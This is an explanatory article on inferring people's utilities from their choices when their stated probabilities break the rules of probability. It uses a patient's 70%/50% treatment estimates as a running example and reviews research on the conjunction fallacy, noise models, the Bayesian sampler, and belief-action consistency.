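# Inferring Human Preferences When Stated Beliefs Are Probabilistically Incoherent

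## What are incoherent beliefs, and why do they matter for inferring preferences?

Preference inference means estimating what a person wants from what they choose, say or do. Economists use it to predict how people will respond to a new tax or product. Artificial intelligence researchers, who often call it value learning, use it to build systems that act for people. Both groups represent how much a person wants an outcome with a number, called a utility, or a reward in machine learning.

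Inferring people's preferences from their choices is hard because choices also depend on beliefs. Someone who leaves an umbrella at home may not mind getting wet, or may think that rain is unlikely. Asking how likely they think rain is can help distinguish these explanations, but people's stated probabilities are often incoherent, meaning that they break the rules of probability. For example, a patient may say that a treatment has a 70% chance of success and a 50% chance of failure, and no single probability of success fits both answers. To infer from the patient's decision how much they value a cure, a researcher must first determine what they believed, and different ways of doing so lead to different estimates.

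### The rules that reports can break

Standard probability theory rests on axioms that Andrei Kolmogorov published in 1933. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) states them, no probability is negative, the whole set of possibilities has probability 1, and the probability that either of two incompatible events happens is the sum of their probabilities. Degrees of belief are coherent if they obey all of these axioms and incoherent otherwise.

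The complement rule, P(A) + P(not A) = 1, holds because an event and its opposite exclude each other and together cover every possibility. The patient's 70% and 50% violate this rule because they add up to 120%.

Additivity applies the same idea to finer divisions. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, give the example of a man in the next seat on a plane. The probability that he is unmarried equals the probability that he is a bachelor plus the probability that he is divorced or widowed. A passenger who answered 40% for unmarried, 30% for bachelor and 20% for divorced or widowed would break the rule, because the last two add up to 50%.

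Monotonicity means that an event is at least as probable as any narrower event it includes. If a household's income falls below $40,000, it also falls below $60,000, so nobody should give the first a higher probability than the second. *Measuring Expectations* (Manski, 2004) describes a telephone survey that asked each respondent about four such thresholds in rising order. Interviewers told respondents whenever a later answer was smaller than an earlier one. Every recorded sequence was coherent, partly because of these prompts.

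Under the conjunction rule, a special case of monotonicity, P(A and B) can never exceed P(B). Tversky and Kahneman's best-known example is Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate with a history of concern about discrimination. Most of their participants ranked "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" as more probable than "bank teller", although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The rule holds whether or not the two attributes are independent. Tversky and Kahneman point out that it also holds in several rival theories of belief that give up other parts of the standard probability calculus. A respondent therefore cannot easily defend the ranking by appealing to a different theory.

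### Incoherent beliefs and false ones

Coherence requires only that a person's probabilities fit together according to the probability axioms, which leave the values themselves almost entirely open. Suppose hospital records show that a treatment succeeds 60% of the time. A patient who gives it a 95% chance of success and a 5% chance of failure has false but coherent beliefs. A second patient, who says 61% and 41%, is nearly right but incoherent, because the two probabilities add up to 102%.

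The two faults also need different tests. A researcher needs facts about the world, in this case the hospital's records, to show that a belief is false, but can detect incoherence from the answers alone. True probabilities obey the rules, so at least one number in any incoherent set must be wrong, but the researcher cannot tell which one from the answers alone.

Economists often assume not only that people's beliefs are coherent but also that they equal the true probabilities, an assumption called rational expectations. People often defend economic models of choice by citing the statistician Leonard Savage, who derived expected utility maximisation from axioms about preference. Manski notes that Savage's axioms do not imply rational expectations or otherwise restrict the content of people's expectations, so someone can satisfy all the axioms and still hold beliefs far from the true probabilities.

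### From choices to utilities

Expected utility is the standard account of how beliefs and wants combine in a choice. The expected utility of an act is an average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by its probability given the act:

EU(act) = Σ P(outcome | act) × U(outcome)

Under expected utility theory, a person should choose the act with the highest expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates this with a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the probability of rain is 0.6. The walker assigns utility 5 to staying dry while carrying an umbrella, 0 to getting wet and 10 to being dry with free hands. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5, and leaving it has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. If the utilities were instead 4, 2 and 8, the walker would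 rank the outcomes in the same order but should leave the umbrella, because leaving it would have an expected utility of 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4 and taking it would have 4.

The distances between utilities matter as well as their order. The zero point and unit are arbitrary, because adding a constant to every utility, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, does not change which act ranks highest. An analyst can therefore assign 0 to one outcome and 1 to a better one, and measure all other outcomes on that scale.

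Preference inference is the calculation in reverse. The analyst observes the act, gets the probabilities from a source other than the choice, and solves for utilities that would make the act the best one available. A range of utilities usually fits, so a single choice yields an inequality rather than a number. The separate source is necessary because choices alone rarely distinguish what a person wants from what the person believes.

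People are also erratic, and few analysts want one odd choice to overturn an estimate. Most therefore use the softmax formula, also called the logit formula, in which better options are more likely but not certain:

P(a) = exp(EU(a)/σ) / Σ exp(EU(b)/σ)

The sum runs over all available options b, and σ sets the amount of noise. With the walker's original utilities and σ = 1, the walker takes the umbrella with probability 0.73. At σ = 0.1 the walker almost always takes it, and at σ = 10 the choice is close to a coin toss. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive the formula for sequences of choices, where the long-run value of an action replaces EU(a). Economists explain the noise by assuming that the person always picks the best option, but for reasons the observer only partly sees. Machine-learning researchers instead assume a direct preference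 for randomising, which Rawat and Rust doubt that people have. In both explanations the randomness is in the choice, and the probabilities inside EU(a) are still coherent.

### Where the choices and the beliefs come from

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) applies this backward reasoning to behaviour that unfolds over many steps, such as driving across a city. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, define the problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. The central difficulty they identify is that many reward functions can fit the same behaviour. In the largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of, researchers inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips. A person's beliefs enter such a model as transition probabilities, the chances that an action in one state leads to each possible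 next state. These sum to 1 by construction, so the model cannot represent someone who gives chances of 70% and 50% to two mutually exclusive outcomes.

Expectations data are survey answers that give the percent chance of future events. According to Manski, economists began to collect them systematically only in the early 1990s, after decades of holding that one should believe what people do, not what they say. One American survey asked workers for the chance that they would lose their job within twelve months, and the New York Fed asks for the chance that inflation will be within each of several ranges. Researchers can check numerical answers against the rules of probability, which they cannot do with phrases such as "fairly likely". If a patient gives success a 70% chance and failure a 50% chance, the answers are incoherent because they add up to more than 100%. A patient who calls both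 "fairly likely" might be just as confused, but a researcher could not show it from those answers.

### A patient who declines a treatment

Suppose the patient who said 70% and 50% now declines the treatment, which can only succeed or fail. The analyst wants to know u, the utility of the patient's present condition, on a scale where success has a utility of 1 and failure has a utility of 0. If u is 0.9, the patient finds the present condition almost as good as a cure, and if u is 0.1, the patient finds it almost as bad as a failed treatment.

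Let p be the probability of success on which the patient acted. The expected utility of the treatment is p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p, while declining gives u for certain. A patient who maximises expected utility declines only if u is at least p, so the refusal implies that p is a lower bound on u. The value the analyst assigns to this bound depends on how they interpret the two reports.

| What the analyst takes p to be | Value of p | What the refusal implies |
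|---|---|---|
| The success report | 0.70 | u ≥ 0.70 |
| One minus the failure report | 0.50 | u ≥ 0.50 |
| The success report divided by the sum of both reports (0.7 / 1.2) | 0.583 | u ≥ 0.583 |

The gap affects what an analyst can predict. Suppose a second treatment has the same two possible results, and the patient fully accepts that its chance of success is 65%. An analyst who relied on the success report would predict another refusal, having inferred that the patient's present condition has a utility of at least 0.70, which is higher than the treatment's expected utility of 0.65. With a floor of 0.50 or 0.583, the analyst could not predict the choice, because u might be 0.6, in which case the patient would accept, or 0.8, in which case the patient would refuse.

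If both reports go into the formula as they stand, 0.7 × U(success) + 0.5 × U(failure), the estimate of what the patient wants depends on the zero point, which is supposed to be arbitrary. With failure at 0 and success at 1, the treatment is worth 0.70, so the refusal implies that the value of the present condition, u, is at least 0.70. Moving failure to −1 and success to 0 keeps every distance the same and turns the value of the present condition into u − 1. The treatment is then worth −0.5, and the refusal implies u ≥ 0.50. With failure at 1 and success at 2, the refusal implies u ≥ 0.90. The bound changes because the weights add up to 1.2, so adding 1 to every utility raises the value of the treatment by 1.2 but the value of the present condition by only 1.

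The patient who said 95% and 5% is badly wrong about the treatment but does not cause this problem, because a refusal implies u ≥ 0.95 on all three readings and wherever the analyst puts the zero. Expected utility requires the probabilities that the person acted on, whether or not they are accurate.

### The Dutch book

Philosophers have a standard argument that incoherent beliefs are irrational. Suppose one ticket pays 1 if the treatment succeeds and another pays 1 if it fails. Someone whose beliefs match the patient's reports, and who values a ticket at its expected payoff, will pay 0.70 for the success ticket and 0.50 for the failure ticket. The pair costs 1.20, but exactly one ticket pays out, so the buyer loses 0.20 whether the treatment succeeds or fails. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book.

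Someone whose beliefs add up to too little can be exploited the same way, by selling tickets instead of buying them. At 0.40 and 0.40, the person would sell both tickets for 0.80 and then owe 1. Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives a similar example for additivity, in which someone believes A to degree 0.4, an incompatible B to degree 0.2, and "A or B" to degree 0.5. This person will buy separate tickets on A and B for a total of 0.60, and sell a ticket on "A or B", which pays the same as the two combined, for 0.50.

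The Dutch book theorem is the general result that if betting prices violate the axioms, some set of bets at those prices guarantees a loss to one side. Lehman and Kemeny independently proved a converse in 1955, which is roughly that prices obeying the axioms allow no such set. The word "coherent" comes from this setting. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, the statistician Bruno de Finetti applied it to degrees of belief that are not open to a Dutch book.

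The argument is weak as a warning about losing money. The patient can refuse to bet, and may never meet anyone who offers the tickets. A generous bookmaker could also reverse the bets and give the patient a certain gain. Real people also don't value bets at their expected payoff. Most would pay only a modest sum for a gamble that has an infinite expected payoff but would almost certainly return little, and this is not obviously foolish.

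Most defenders of the argument therefore treat the sure loss as a symptom of inconsistency. Christensen (1996), in *Dutch-Book Arguments Depragmatized*, draws a parallel with ordinary logic: being more confident of P than of "P or Q" looks like the same kind of failing as believing P while disbelieving "P or Q". Schwarz (2018), in *Spelling out a Dutch Book argument*, tries to make the step from bets to beliefs explicit. For any person with incoherent beliefs, Schwarz imagines a counterpart who has the same beliefs, cares only about the money in the transaction at hand and always maximises expected utility. The counterpart buys the tickets and loses for certain. The counterpart's desires and way of choosing are not at fault, so the beliefs must be, and the original person shares them. Schwarz is not entirely happy with the premise that the counterpart's choices are irrational, since someone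 who looks at one transaction at a time does not care about the total.

Even if the argument succeeds, incoherence sometimes looks excusable. The axioms require full confidence in every logical truth, including those nobody has recognised yet. A person with no idea whether a complicated formula is a logical truth seems more reasonable assigning it 50% confidence than 100%, but is incoherent if the formula is one.

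None of this helps to find u, because the calculation does not use the value of the patient's present condition. Schwarz's counterpart has the patient's beliefs but somebody else's desires. The argument works only if the counterpart is assumed to want money, because then any fault must lie in the beliefs. If a patient in constant pain and a comfortable patient both said 70% and 50%, and both priced tickets at their expected payoff, they would buy the same two tickets and lose the same 0.20.

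## How often do people report incoherent probabilities, and what produces them?

Incoherent answers like the patient's are common, but the rate varies with the events and the wording of the question. In some experiments about 7% of answers break the conjunction rule, and in others nearly all do. Psychologists disagree about the cause, and the cause matters more to an analyst than the rate. If the patient holds a coherent belief and reports it with random error, the analyst can try to average the error away. If the patient instead formed each answer only when asked, there may be no single belief to recover.

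### Conjunction errors in experiments

In the Linda study, Tversky and Kahneman asked participants to rank eight statements about Linda by probability. They ran the same test with Bill, whose description suits an accountant better than a jazz player. Across both problems, 88% of the rankings broke the conjunction rule. Doctoral students who had taken several advanced courses in probability and decision theory did about as badly as undergraduates who had taken none.

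Another group ranked the statements by how closely Linda or Bill resembled a typical bank teller, accountant and so on. Their average rankings almost matched the average probability rankings, with correlations of 0.98 for Linda and 0.96 for Bill. Tversky and Kahneman concluded that people judge probability by resemblance, a shortcut they call the representativeness heuristic. When they described Linda only as a "31-year-old woman", almost everyone followed the conjunction rule.

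Misinterpreted options are unlikely to explain such rankings in general, although the popular ranking would be correct if participants read "bank teller" as "bank teller who is not a feminist". Tversky and Kahneman asked 103 physicians to rank the symptoms that a patient might have, for example after a blood clot in the lung. Across five such problems, an average of 91% ranked the combination of a likely and an unlikely symptom above the unlikely symptom alone. The instructions said that a patient could have several of the symptoms, and 60 of the 62 physicians who answered a follow-up question had understood them that way.

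Small changes in wording can remove most of the errors. Tversky and Kahneman asked students to estimate how many men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and how many were both over 55 and had had a heart attack.

| How they put the question | Students | Gave the narrower group the higher figure |
|---|---|---|
| As percentages | 147 | 65% |
| As percentages, after estimating the share over 55 | 159 | 31% |
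| As numbers out of 100 men | 117 | 25% |
| As numbers out of 100 men, after estimating the number over 55 | 360 | 11% |

Tversky and Kahneman designed their problems to elicit errors, and they warn that the results do not show how common such errors are in general. Fisk and Pidgeon (1996) used a wider range of events and found conjunction fallacy rates from 7% to 84% (reproduced in Costello and Watts, 2016, *Explaining High Conjunction Fallacy Rates*). The rates tend to be highest when the question combines a likely event with an unlikely one, as the Linda problem does.

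Training in statistics sometimes helps. When Tversky and Kahneman asked for ratings of just the two critical statements about Linda, 36% of graduate students with several statistics courses made the error, compared with 82% of undergraduates. Training made no difference when the two statements were part of a list of eight. It seems to help people notice that the conjunction rule applies, without changing their first impression. The physicians made the error despite knowing the subject matter. Professional forecasters did no better in 1982, when one group gave a 0.14% chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the next year, and another gave a 0.47% chance of a suspension together with a Russian invasion of Poland. The two groups' answers cannot both be right, although no single forecaster contradicted themselves.

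### Incoherence and answers of 50 in surveys

Large surveys rarely give an accurate rate of incoherent answers, partly because interviewers often correct respondents who give a higher probability to a narrower event. *What can we learn from the fifties?* (Gouret, 2015) describes a contradiction that these corrections miss. Between 1999 and 2001, the American Survey of Economic Expectations asked people to imagine investing $1,000 in a mutual fund. Respondents gave the lowest and highest values they thought possible a year later, and then the percent chance that the investment would be worth more than each of four thresholds. For about 70% of respondents, the first threshold was no higher than the lowest value they had given. Someone who says that the investment cannot fall below $600 should be almost certain that it will be worth more than $500, so a much lower probability contradicts their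 earlier answer.

Gouret accepted up to a 10% chance of a value outside the range, since respondents might use "lowest" and "highest" loosely. An answer counted as uninformative only if it was at least 40 percentage points away from what the respondent's own range implied. Even by this generous standard, 240 of 1,231 first answers (about one in five) were uninformative. The true share may be higher, because the test usually cannot classify an answer when the threshold lies inside the range.

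Most of these failures were answers of 50%. Psychologists have long suspected that many people say "fifty-fifty" when they have no idea, and Gouret's figures support this: at least 65% of the 50% answers in the survey carried no information. In the 2008 Health and Retirement Study, a survey of Americans over 50, 3,399 of the 15,727 people asked about the stock market said 50%. When asked whether they thought a rise and a fall were equally likely or were just unsure, 62% of them chose "unsure", or about one in seven of everyone asked about the stock market.

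Excluding answers of 50% would not remove all the uninformative ones. In Gouret's data, 90 of the 240 uninformative answers were other numbers, mostly multiples of five or ten. Some coherent answers are also doubtful. Of the 1,125 people who answered all four threshold questions, 120 gave the same number each time. With thresholds of $500, $900, $1,000 and $1,100, four answers of 50% are coherent, but they imply that the fund has no chance of ending the year between $500 and $1,100. *Survey Measurement of Probabilistic Macroeconomic Expectations* (Manski, 2017) lists other reasons to doubt that survey answers reveal precise probabilities, including rounding and the possibility that people's stated expectations partly reflect what they want.

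In the survey closest to the patient's case, conducted shortly before the 2020 American presidential election, Huang and colleagues asked 1,451 people for 78 probabilities each, such as the chance that Joe Biden would win Ohio and the chance that Donald Trump would. Participants' answers for an event and its opposite did not reliably add up to 100%. *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* (Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, 2026) calls this surprising, since the two questions appeared in the same block. Earlier studies had mostly found that people come close to 100% when the opposition is explicit, and Imannezhad and colleagues caution that nobody has established how widely the new result holds. They also asked GPT-5, a language model, to answer as 553 of the participants. Its answers for opposites added up to almost exactly 100%, so an analyst who tested a correction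 method on simulated respondents like these would find too little incoherence to correct.

### Random noise in memory

Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, argue that people follow the rules of probability but misread their own memories. On their account, someone estimating the chance of rain goes through remembered days and counts the rainy ones. Each day has a mark for "rain" or "no rain", and the person misreads each mark with some small probability d.

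Misreadings in the two directions do not cancel out. Suppose that 20 of 100 remembered days were rainy and d is 0.1. On average the person recognises 18 of the 20 rainy days but also mistakes 8 of the 80 dry days for rainy ones, and so estimates 26%. If the correct proportion is p, the average estimate is

(1 − 2d)p + d

Noise therefore raises low probabilities, lowers high ones and leaves 50% unchanged. For n events of which exactly one must happen, the correct probabilities add up to 1, so the average estimates add up to (1 − 2d) + nd, or 1 + (n − 2)d. If four such events have probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, the average estimates at d = 0.1 are 42%, 34%, 26% and 18%, which add up to 120%. For an event and its opposite, n = 2, so the noise terms cancel and the average sum is exactly 1. This matches psychologists' earlier findings that estimates for several exclusive events add up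 to more than 100%, while the sums for pairs of opposites scatter around 100%.

The formula also yields a more demanding test. Probability theory requires that

P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0

Each estimate includes one d, and the sum adds two estimates and subtracts two, so the noise should cancel on average. Costello and Watts computed this sum from 83 people's estimates for pairs of weather events in Ireland. About half of the estimates for "A and B" broke the conjunction rule, but the sum averaged only 0.66 on a 100-point scale. The sum was no further from zero for people who made many conjunction errors than for people who made few.

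A second experiment, with 66 people, also used sums in which the noise should not cancel. For instance, P(A and B) + P(A and not B) − P(A) should be zero under probability theory, but the model predicts d. Four sums with a predicted value of d averaged between 22.5 and 26.5 points. Two sums with a predicted value of 2d averaged 48.7 and 52.7, about twice as much. These results strongly support the model, although they imply that people misread about one memory in four.

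The cancelling sums are weaker evidence than they appear. In their second experiment, Costello and Watts used two of them, which averaged −3.90 and 3.82. The combined average was −0.01 because these errors offset each other. If the 594 values behind each average were independent, both averages would be more than three standard errors from zero. A rival theory also predicts a sum of zero. Nilsson and colleagues proposed that people estimate "A and B" as a weighted average of the two probabilities, with more weight on the lower one, and reverse the weights for "A or B". The two estimates then always add up to P(A) + P(B), even though the person is not following probability theory.

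In the original noise model, the average estimate for "A and B" can never exceed the average for A, so random error should produce a violation at most half the time. In the Linda problem, Tversky and Kahneman found a rate of 85% even when participants saw only the two critical statements. In their 2016 paper, Costello and Watts therefore assume that people misread conjunctions more often than single events. If someone's memories imply a 10% chance that Linda is a bank teller and a 9% chance that she is a feminist bank teller, error rates of 0.10 for the single event and 0.15 for the conjunction give average estimates of 18% and 21.3%, so the conjunction gets the higher estimate. A simulation of this version came within 4 percentage points of Fisk and Pidgeon's rates on average, but the underlying probability of every conjunction was a free parameter, so a good fit was not hard to get. The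 simulation also produced a rate of only 66% where Fisk and Pidgeon had observed their highest, 84%.

Experiments by Zhao and colleagues (2009) provide some independent support for the extra noise. People looked at sets of coloured shapes and estimated, for example, how many were red or how many were red squares. Estimates for combinations varied more and were further from the truth than estimates for single features. The best-fitting error rates were 0.05 for single features and 0.09 for combinations, far below the 0.25 that the weather judgments imply. An analyst therefore cannot measure d with one set of questions and assume that the same value applies to another.

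### Small samples and hedged estimates

Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020), in *The Bayesian Sampler*, derive the same pull towards 50% without any misreading. They suggest that people judge an event by recalling or imagining a few cases. A raw proportion from so few cases would often be extreme. Someone who imagines one throw at a coconut and sees it hit should not conclude that every throw will. People therefore hedge, as though they had seen a few extra cases on each side. If the event happens in k of N imagined cases, the estimate is

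(k + β) / (N + 2β)

where β is the number of extra cases on each side. With β = 1, one hit in one throw gives an estimate of two thirds. On average the formula gives the same straight line as the noise model, with d = β/(N + 2β), so eight cases and β = 1 give d = 0.1. People draw new cases for each question, which is why their answers do not fit together.

In the noise model, the pull towards 50% is an error, while in the Bayesian sampler it makes estimates from small samples more accurate but somewhat less coherent. Both this pull and the random variation in estimates shrink as a person considers more cases, which suggests that careful respondents should be more coherent and more accurate. *Clarifying the relationship between coherence and accuracy in probability judgments* reports a positive relationship between the two and uses the sampler to show why earlier studies could have missed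 it.

The two models predict the same averages for single events, conjunctions and disjunctions, so most of the evidence for the noise model supports the sampler equally well. Their predictions differ for conditional probabilities, such as the chance of rain given that the day is cold. In two experiments, Zhu and colleagues found that the sampler matched average answers to these questions better. Which model better fit the spread of individual answers depended on how many cases the researchers assumed people imagine. The weather data are also hard to explain with the sampler. If β is 1, an error rate of 0.25 corresponds to only two imagined cases per question. Zhu and colleagues also estimated β from how often English speakers use phrases such as "likely" and "doubtful", and got 0.27. At that value, even a single case gives an error rate d of only about 0.18.

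### Descriptions and uncertainty

In the noise model and the basic sampler, the wording of a question makes no difference as long as the event is the same. In the support theory of Tversky and Koehler (1994), people attach probabilities to descriptions of events. A description that lists the ways something could happen draws attention to each of them and so raises the probability people assign to it. This explains why estimates for the parts of an event add up to more than the estimate for the whole. It does not by itself explain why estimates for an event and its opposite add up to 100% on average. Costello and Watts, who criticize the theory, point out that Tversky and Koehler needed a separate assumption for this, whereas it follows from the noise model.

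Listing specific examples does not always raise an estimate, however. People give lower probabilities when a question mentions unlikely examples than when it mentions likely ones, an effect that *The samplr package* lists among the patterns that sampling models can reproduce. Zhu and colleagues attribute it to where people start searching for relevant cases. Likely examples lead them straight to many such cases, while unlikely ones send them looking for cases that are hard to find. The effect still supports the broader claim that wording changes the answer, and random misreading at a fixed rate would not produce it.

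Enke and Graeber (2023) study cognitive uncertainty, which is people's own sense that they do not know the right answer. The less sure people are, the closer their answers move to 50:50. In the simplest version of this account, a person who puts weight w on their own belief p answers wp + (1 − w)/2. This is the same straight line as in the noise model, with w in place of 1 − 2d. An advantage of this account is that a survey can ask people how sure they are, as the Health and Retirement Study did with respondents who said 50%.

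### Recent tests

The straight line may be wrong. It implies that the distortion is greatest at 0% and 100%, and that nobody's average answer can be below d. If d = 0.1, an average answer of 5% would correspond to a correct probability of about −6%. *The Bayesian Origin of the Probability Weighting Function* (Tong, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) analysed data from 86 people who estimated what percentage of the dots on a screen were a given colour. People overestimated small percentages and underestimated large ones, but the errors followed an S-shaped curve that flattens out near the ends of the scale. Tong and colleagues explain this with a model in which the mind records proportions noisily and then makes its best guess. The model reproduced the curve only if people perceive proportions near 0% and 100% more precisely than those in the middle. Enke and Graeber's account, which Tong and colleagues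 treat as a special case of theirs, also includes this greater precision near the ends. Estimating dots is different from predicting the result of a treatment, but the finding suggests that stretching every answer away from 50% by the same factor may be a mistake.

People also differ in the kind of error they make. *Who is More Bayesian* (2025) models experiments in which participants combined prior odds with new evidence, and it identifies two types of participant. One type gave answers that scattered widely around the correct probability, without bias in either direction. The other gave steadier answers that moved too little with the evidence. The unbiased participants had the lower expected chance of winning, because noise lowered their chances more than underreaction lowered the other group's. Averaging repeated answers would reduce the first type's noise but not the second type's bias.

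Repeated answers can also show whether noise creates conjunction errors or hides them. Nilsson and colleagues (2009) asked participants for 360 probabilities twice, and found conjunction errors more often in the average of a person's two answers than in the single answers. If the errors were only noise around coherent averages, averaging should have made them less common. Costello and Watts dispute the interpretation, and in their own data errors became more common as people's answers varied more. A later version of their model can account for both findings, because extra noise in conjunctions makes some of the averages incoherent.

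The 2020 election study more directly challenges both the noise model and the sampler, which predict that estimates for an event and its opposite add up to 100% on average. According to Imannezhad and colleagues, Huang and colleagues got better predictions from a "quantum" model than from the Bayesian sampler. The quantum model borrows mathematics from quantum physics and assumes that answering one question changes the state of mind that produces the next answer. In that model, the order of the questions matters, and the sum can differ systematically from 100%.

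These findings bear on an older dispute about whether people have coherent beliefs behind their incoherent reports. Tversky and Kahneman quote, but do not share, the statistician Dennis Lindley's hope that "inside every incoherent person there is a coherent one trying to get out". Costello and Watts's cancelling sums are probably the best evidence for Lindley's view, at least for familiar, repeated events such as the weather. The effects of wording and the election data are evidence against it.

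### What the patient's answers could mean

If the noise model is right, the patient has a single belief p about success, and noise made the two reports sum to 120%. The patient reported a 70% chance of success and a 50% chance of failure. The second report implies a 50% chance of success, so the midpoint of the two estimates is 60%. Correcting for the average pull towards 50% then gives p = (0.60 − d)/(1 − 2d), which is 0.625 if d is 0.1 and 0.70 if d is 0.25. If the patient acted on this underlying belief, these values would replace the earlier candidates for the lower bound on u, the utility of the patient's present condition.

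The Bayesian sampler gives a similar estimate. With eight imagined cases per question and β = 1, a report of 70% for success means six successes in eight cases, and a report of 50% for failure means four failures in eight different cases. Pooling them gives 10 successes in 16, or 0.625 again. A sum of 120% is only about one standard deviation above 100%, so it would be unremarkable for such a person. If the analyst asked again after the patient had forgotten the first answers, the new sum would be about as likely to fall below 100% as above it.

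Cognitive uncertainty gives a higher figure. If it pulled both answers equally towards 50:50, they would still add up to 100%. Without random error, the patient could therefore have answered 70% and 50% only if they were completely unsure when answering the question about failure. In that case, the patient meant "I don't know" by 50%, and the analyst should set that answer aside. The 70% may also be a cautious version of a stronger belief. If the patient weighted that belief and 50:50 equally, the belief was 90%, and the refusal would imply that u is at least 0.90.

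Under support theory, the incoherence may come from how the questions were worded. If the patient's doctor asked about "success" in one word but described failure as infection, relapse or a second operation, the list may have inflated the 50% given for failure. The analyst would then have more reason to trust the 70% given for success, and asking again in the same words would not bring the sum to 100%. If Tversky and Kahneman are right that incoherence can also exist in the underlying beliefs, the two numbers may reflect two separate impressions rather than a single p. The analyst then can't infer a definite lower bound on u from the refusal without knowing which impression, if either, the patient acted on.

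## Do people's choices follow the incoherent beliefs they state?

People's choices tend to move with their stated beliefs, but more weakly than expected utility theory predicts, and some people may not use probabilities at all. To infer what someone wants, an analyst needs the decision weight, which is the number that multiplied an outcome's utility when the person chose. The patient's decision weight for success may be the 0.7 they reported or a quite different number. Finding out requires data on both the stated beliefs and the choices of the same people, preferably about the same events. Such data are scarce for incoherent beliefs because several of the best surveys require coherent answers.

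### Bets on the 2024 election

Miao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Political Identity and Conjunction Fallacy*, tested whether people break the conjunction rule when they price bets as well as when they state probabilities. Just before the 2024 American presidential election, 1,148 people priced bets on 14 events and then stated a probability for each. Of these people, 384 took the basic version, in which two of the events were a win for Donald Trump and a win for Kamala Harris. Four were economic, such as a fall in unemployment by September 2025, and the other eight combined an election result with an economic one. Each bet paid $5 if the event happened. Participants chose between the bet and a series of sure amounts from $0 to $5, and their price for the bet was the amount at which they switched to the sure money.

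A bet on "Harris wins and unemployment falls" pays only if a bet on "unemployment falls" would pay too. Someone who cares only about the money should never put a higher price on the combination than on "unemployment falls" alone, whatever they believe and however much they dislike risk. Miao and colleagues counted an error when someone priced the combination more than $0.25 above either part. For stated probabilities they allowed five percentage points, which is about the same tolerance because $0.25 is 5% of the prize.

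| Combination | Error in prices | Error in stated probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Own candidate wins, economy improves | 44% | 61% |
| Own candidate loses, economy worsens | 42% | 51% |
| Own candidate wins, economy worsens | 33% | 32% |
| Own candidate loses, economy improves | 32% | 27% |

Both kinds of error were more common when the two outcomes were congruent, that is, both good or both bad from the participant's partisan point of view. Naming the economic outcome first made no difference. The effect of congruence disappeared in a version where the economic event was neutral, such as whether a digit of the unemployment rate would be odd or even. The effect came almost entirely from Democrats. When even the smallest errors were counted, congruence raised their rate of pricing errors by 16 to 18 percentage points and Republicans' rate by 2 to 4.

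So people made conjunction errors when pricing bets as well as when stating probabilities, but the two did not always match. For congruent combinations, participants broke the rule less often in their prices than in their stated probabilities, and belief errors only weakly predicted who would make pricing errors. According to the regression estimates, about 30% of people whose stated probabilities obeyed the rule still overpriced bets that combined a win for their own candidate with bad economic news, compared with about 41% of people whose stated probabilities broke it. Controlling for belief errors reduced the effect of congruence on pricing errors by only about a third.

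Miao and colleagues conclude that belief errors explain only part of the pricing errors, and that people also care about which event they are paid for. A Democrat may value $5 more highly if it comes with a Harris victory. At the same stated probability, participants put higher prices on a win for their own candidate than on a win for the other one. People may also like some kinds of uncertainty better than others. In an older experiment, students at Berkeley preferred betting on the temperature in San Francisco to betting on Istanbul's.

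Ordinary noise could produce much of the same pattern, which weakens the case for these extra preferences. A Democrat with coherent beliefs might think there is a 45% chance that unemployment falls and a 40% chance that Harris wins and unemployment falls. A small error could then lead them to price the combination above "unemployment falls". If they give only a 10% chance to Harris winning and unemployment rising, they would have to make a very large error to price that combination above either of its parts. Noise would therefore cause more violations for congruent combinations, but it would not create a difference between odd and even digits, which have nothing to do with who wins. Miao and colleagues point out that completely random prices would break the rule about 60% of the time, far more often than their participants did. That rules out completely random pricing, but participants could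 still have had coherent values and made moderate mistakes.

Another reason for caution is that participants earned nothing for accurate probabilities. Miao and colleagues chose this design deliberately, partly because the usual ways of paying for accuracy can distort the answers. But people may answer carelessly when nothing depends on what they say, which would make their beliefs seem to influence the prices less than they did.

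### Players who act against their own predictions

Players in economic games often choose actions that don't fit what they say they expect. A player's best response is the action that would earn the most on average if their beliefs about the opponent were right. In *Stated Beliefs and Play in Normal-Form Games*, Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker (2008) had people play 14 two-person games with three actions for each player, and asked them which actions they expected their opponents to take. On average, players failed to give the best response to their stated beliefs in almost half of the games, compared with about two thirds for someone choosing at random. Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker then tested whether the same beliefs, with some decision noise, could explain both the actions and the statements, and rejected that hypothesis.

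Their explanation is that people see a game differently when they choose and when they predict. Players seemed to pay more attention to the opponent's incentives when stating beliefs, so their statements showed deeper strategic thinking than their actions did. If that is right, asking people for their beliefs may prompt them to work out a belief that played no part in their choice.

Wolff and Folli (2024), in *Why Is Belief-Action Consistency so Low?*, list seven earlier studies in which players gave the best response to their stated beliefs between 52% and 89% of the time. The 89% comes from games with only two actions, where a random choice would be the best response half the time. In their own main experiment, 55 participants repeatedly chose one of four boxes and could win €7 by choosing a different box from someone in an earlier experiment. The best response was the box they thought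 the other person was least likely to have chosen. Participants also stated a probability for each box, and accuracy improved their chance of a second €7 prize. When a single box had the lowest stated probability, participants chose it only 68% of the time.

Wolff and Folli suggest that many people have a range of plausible probabilities rather than a single settled one, and draw from it each time they need a belief, much as people in the Bayesian sampler draw new cases for each question. The report and the choice then rest on different draws. Suppose there are two options and each draw independently has a 20% chance of favouring the wrong one. The choice and the report agree when both draws are right or both are wrong, so the probability of agreement is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Such a person fails to follow their stated belief about a third of the time, even though they always follow the belief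 they have when they choose.

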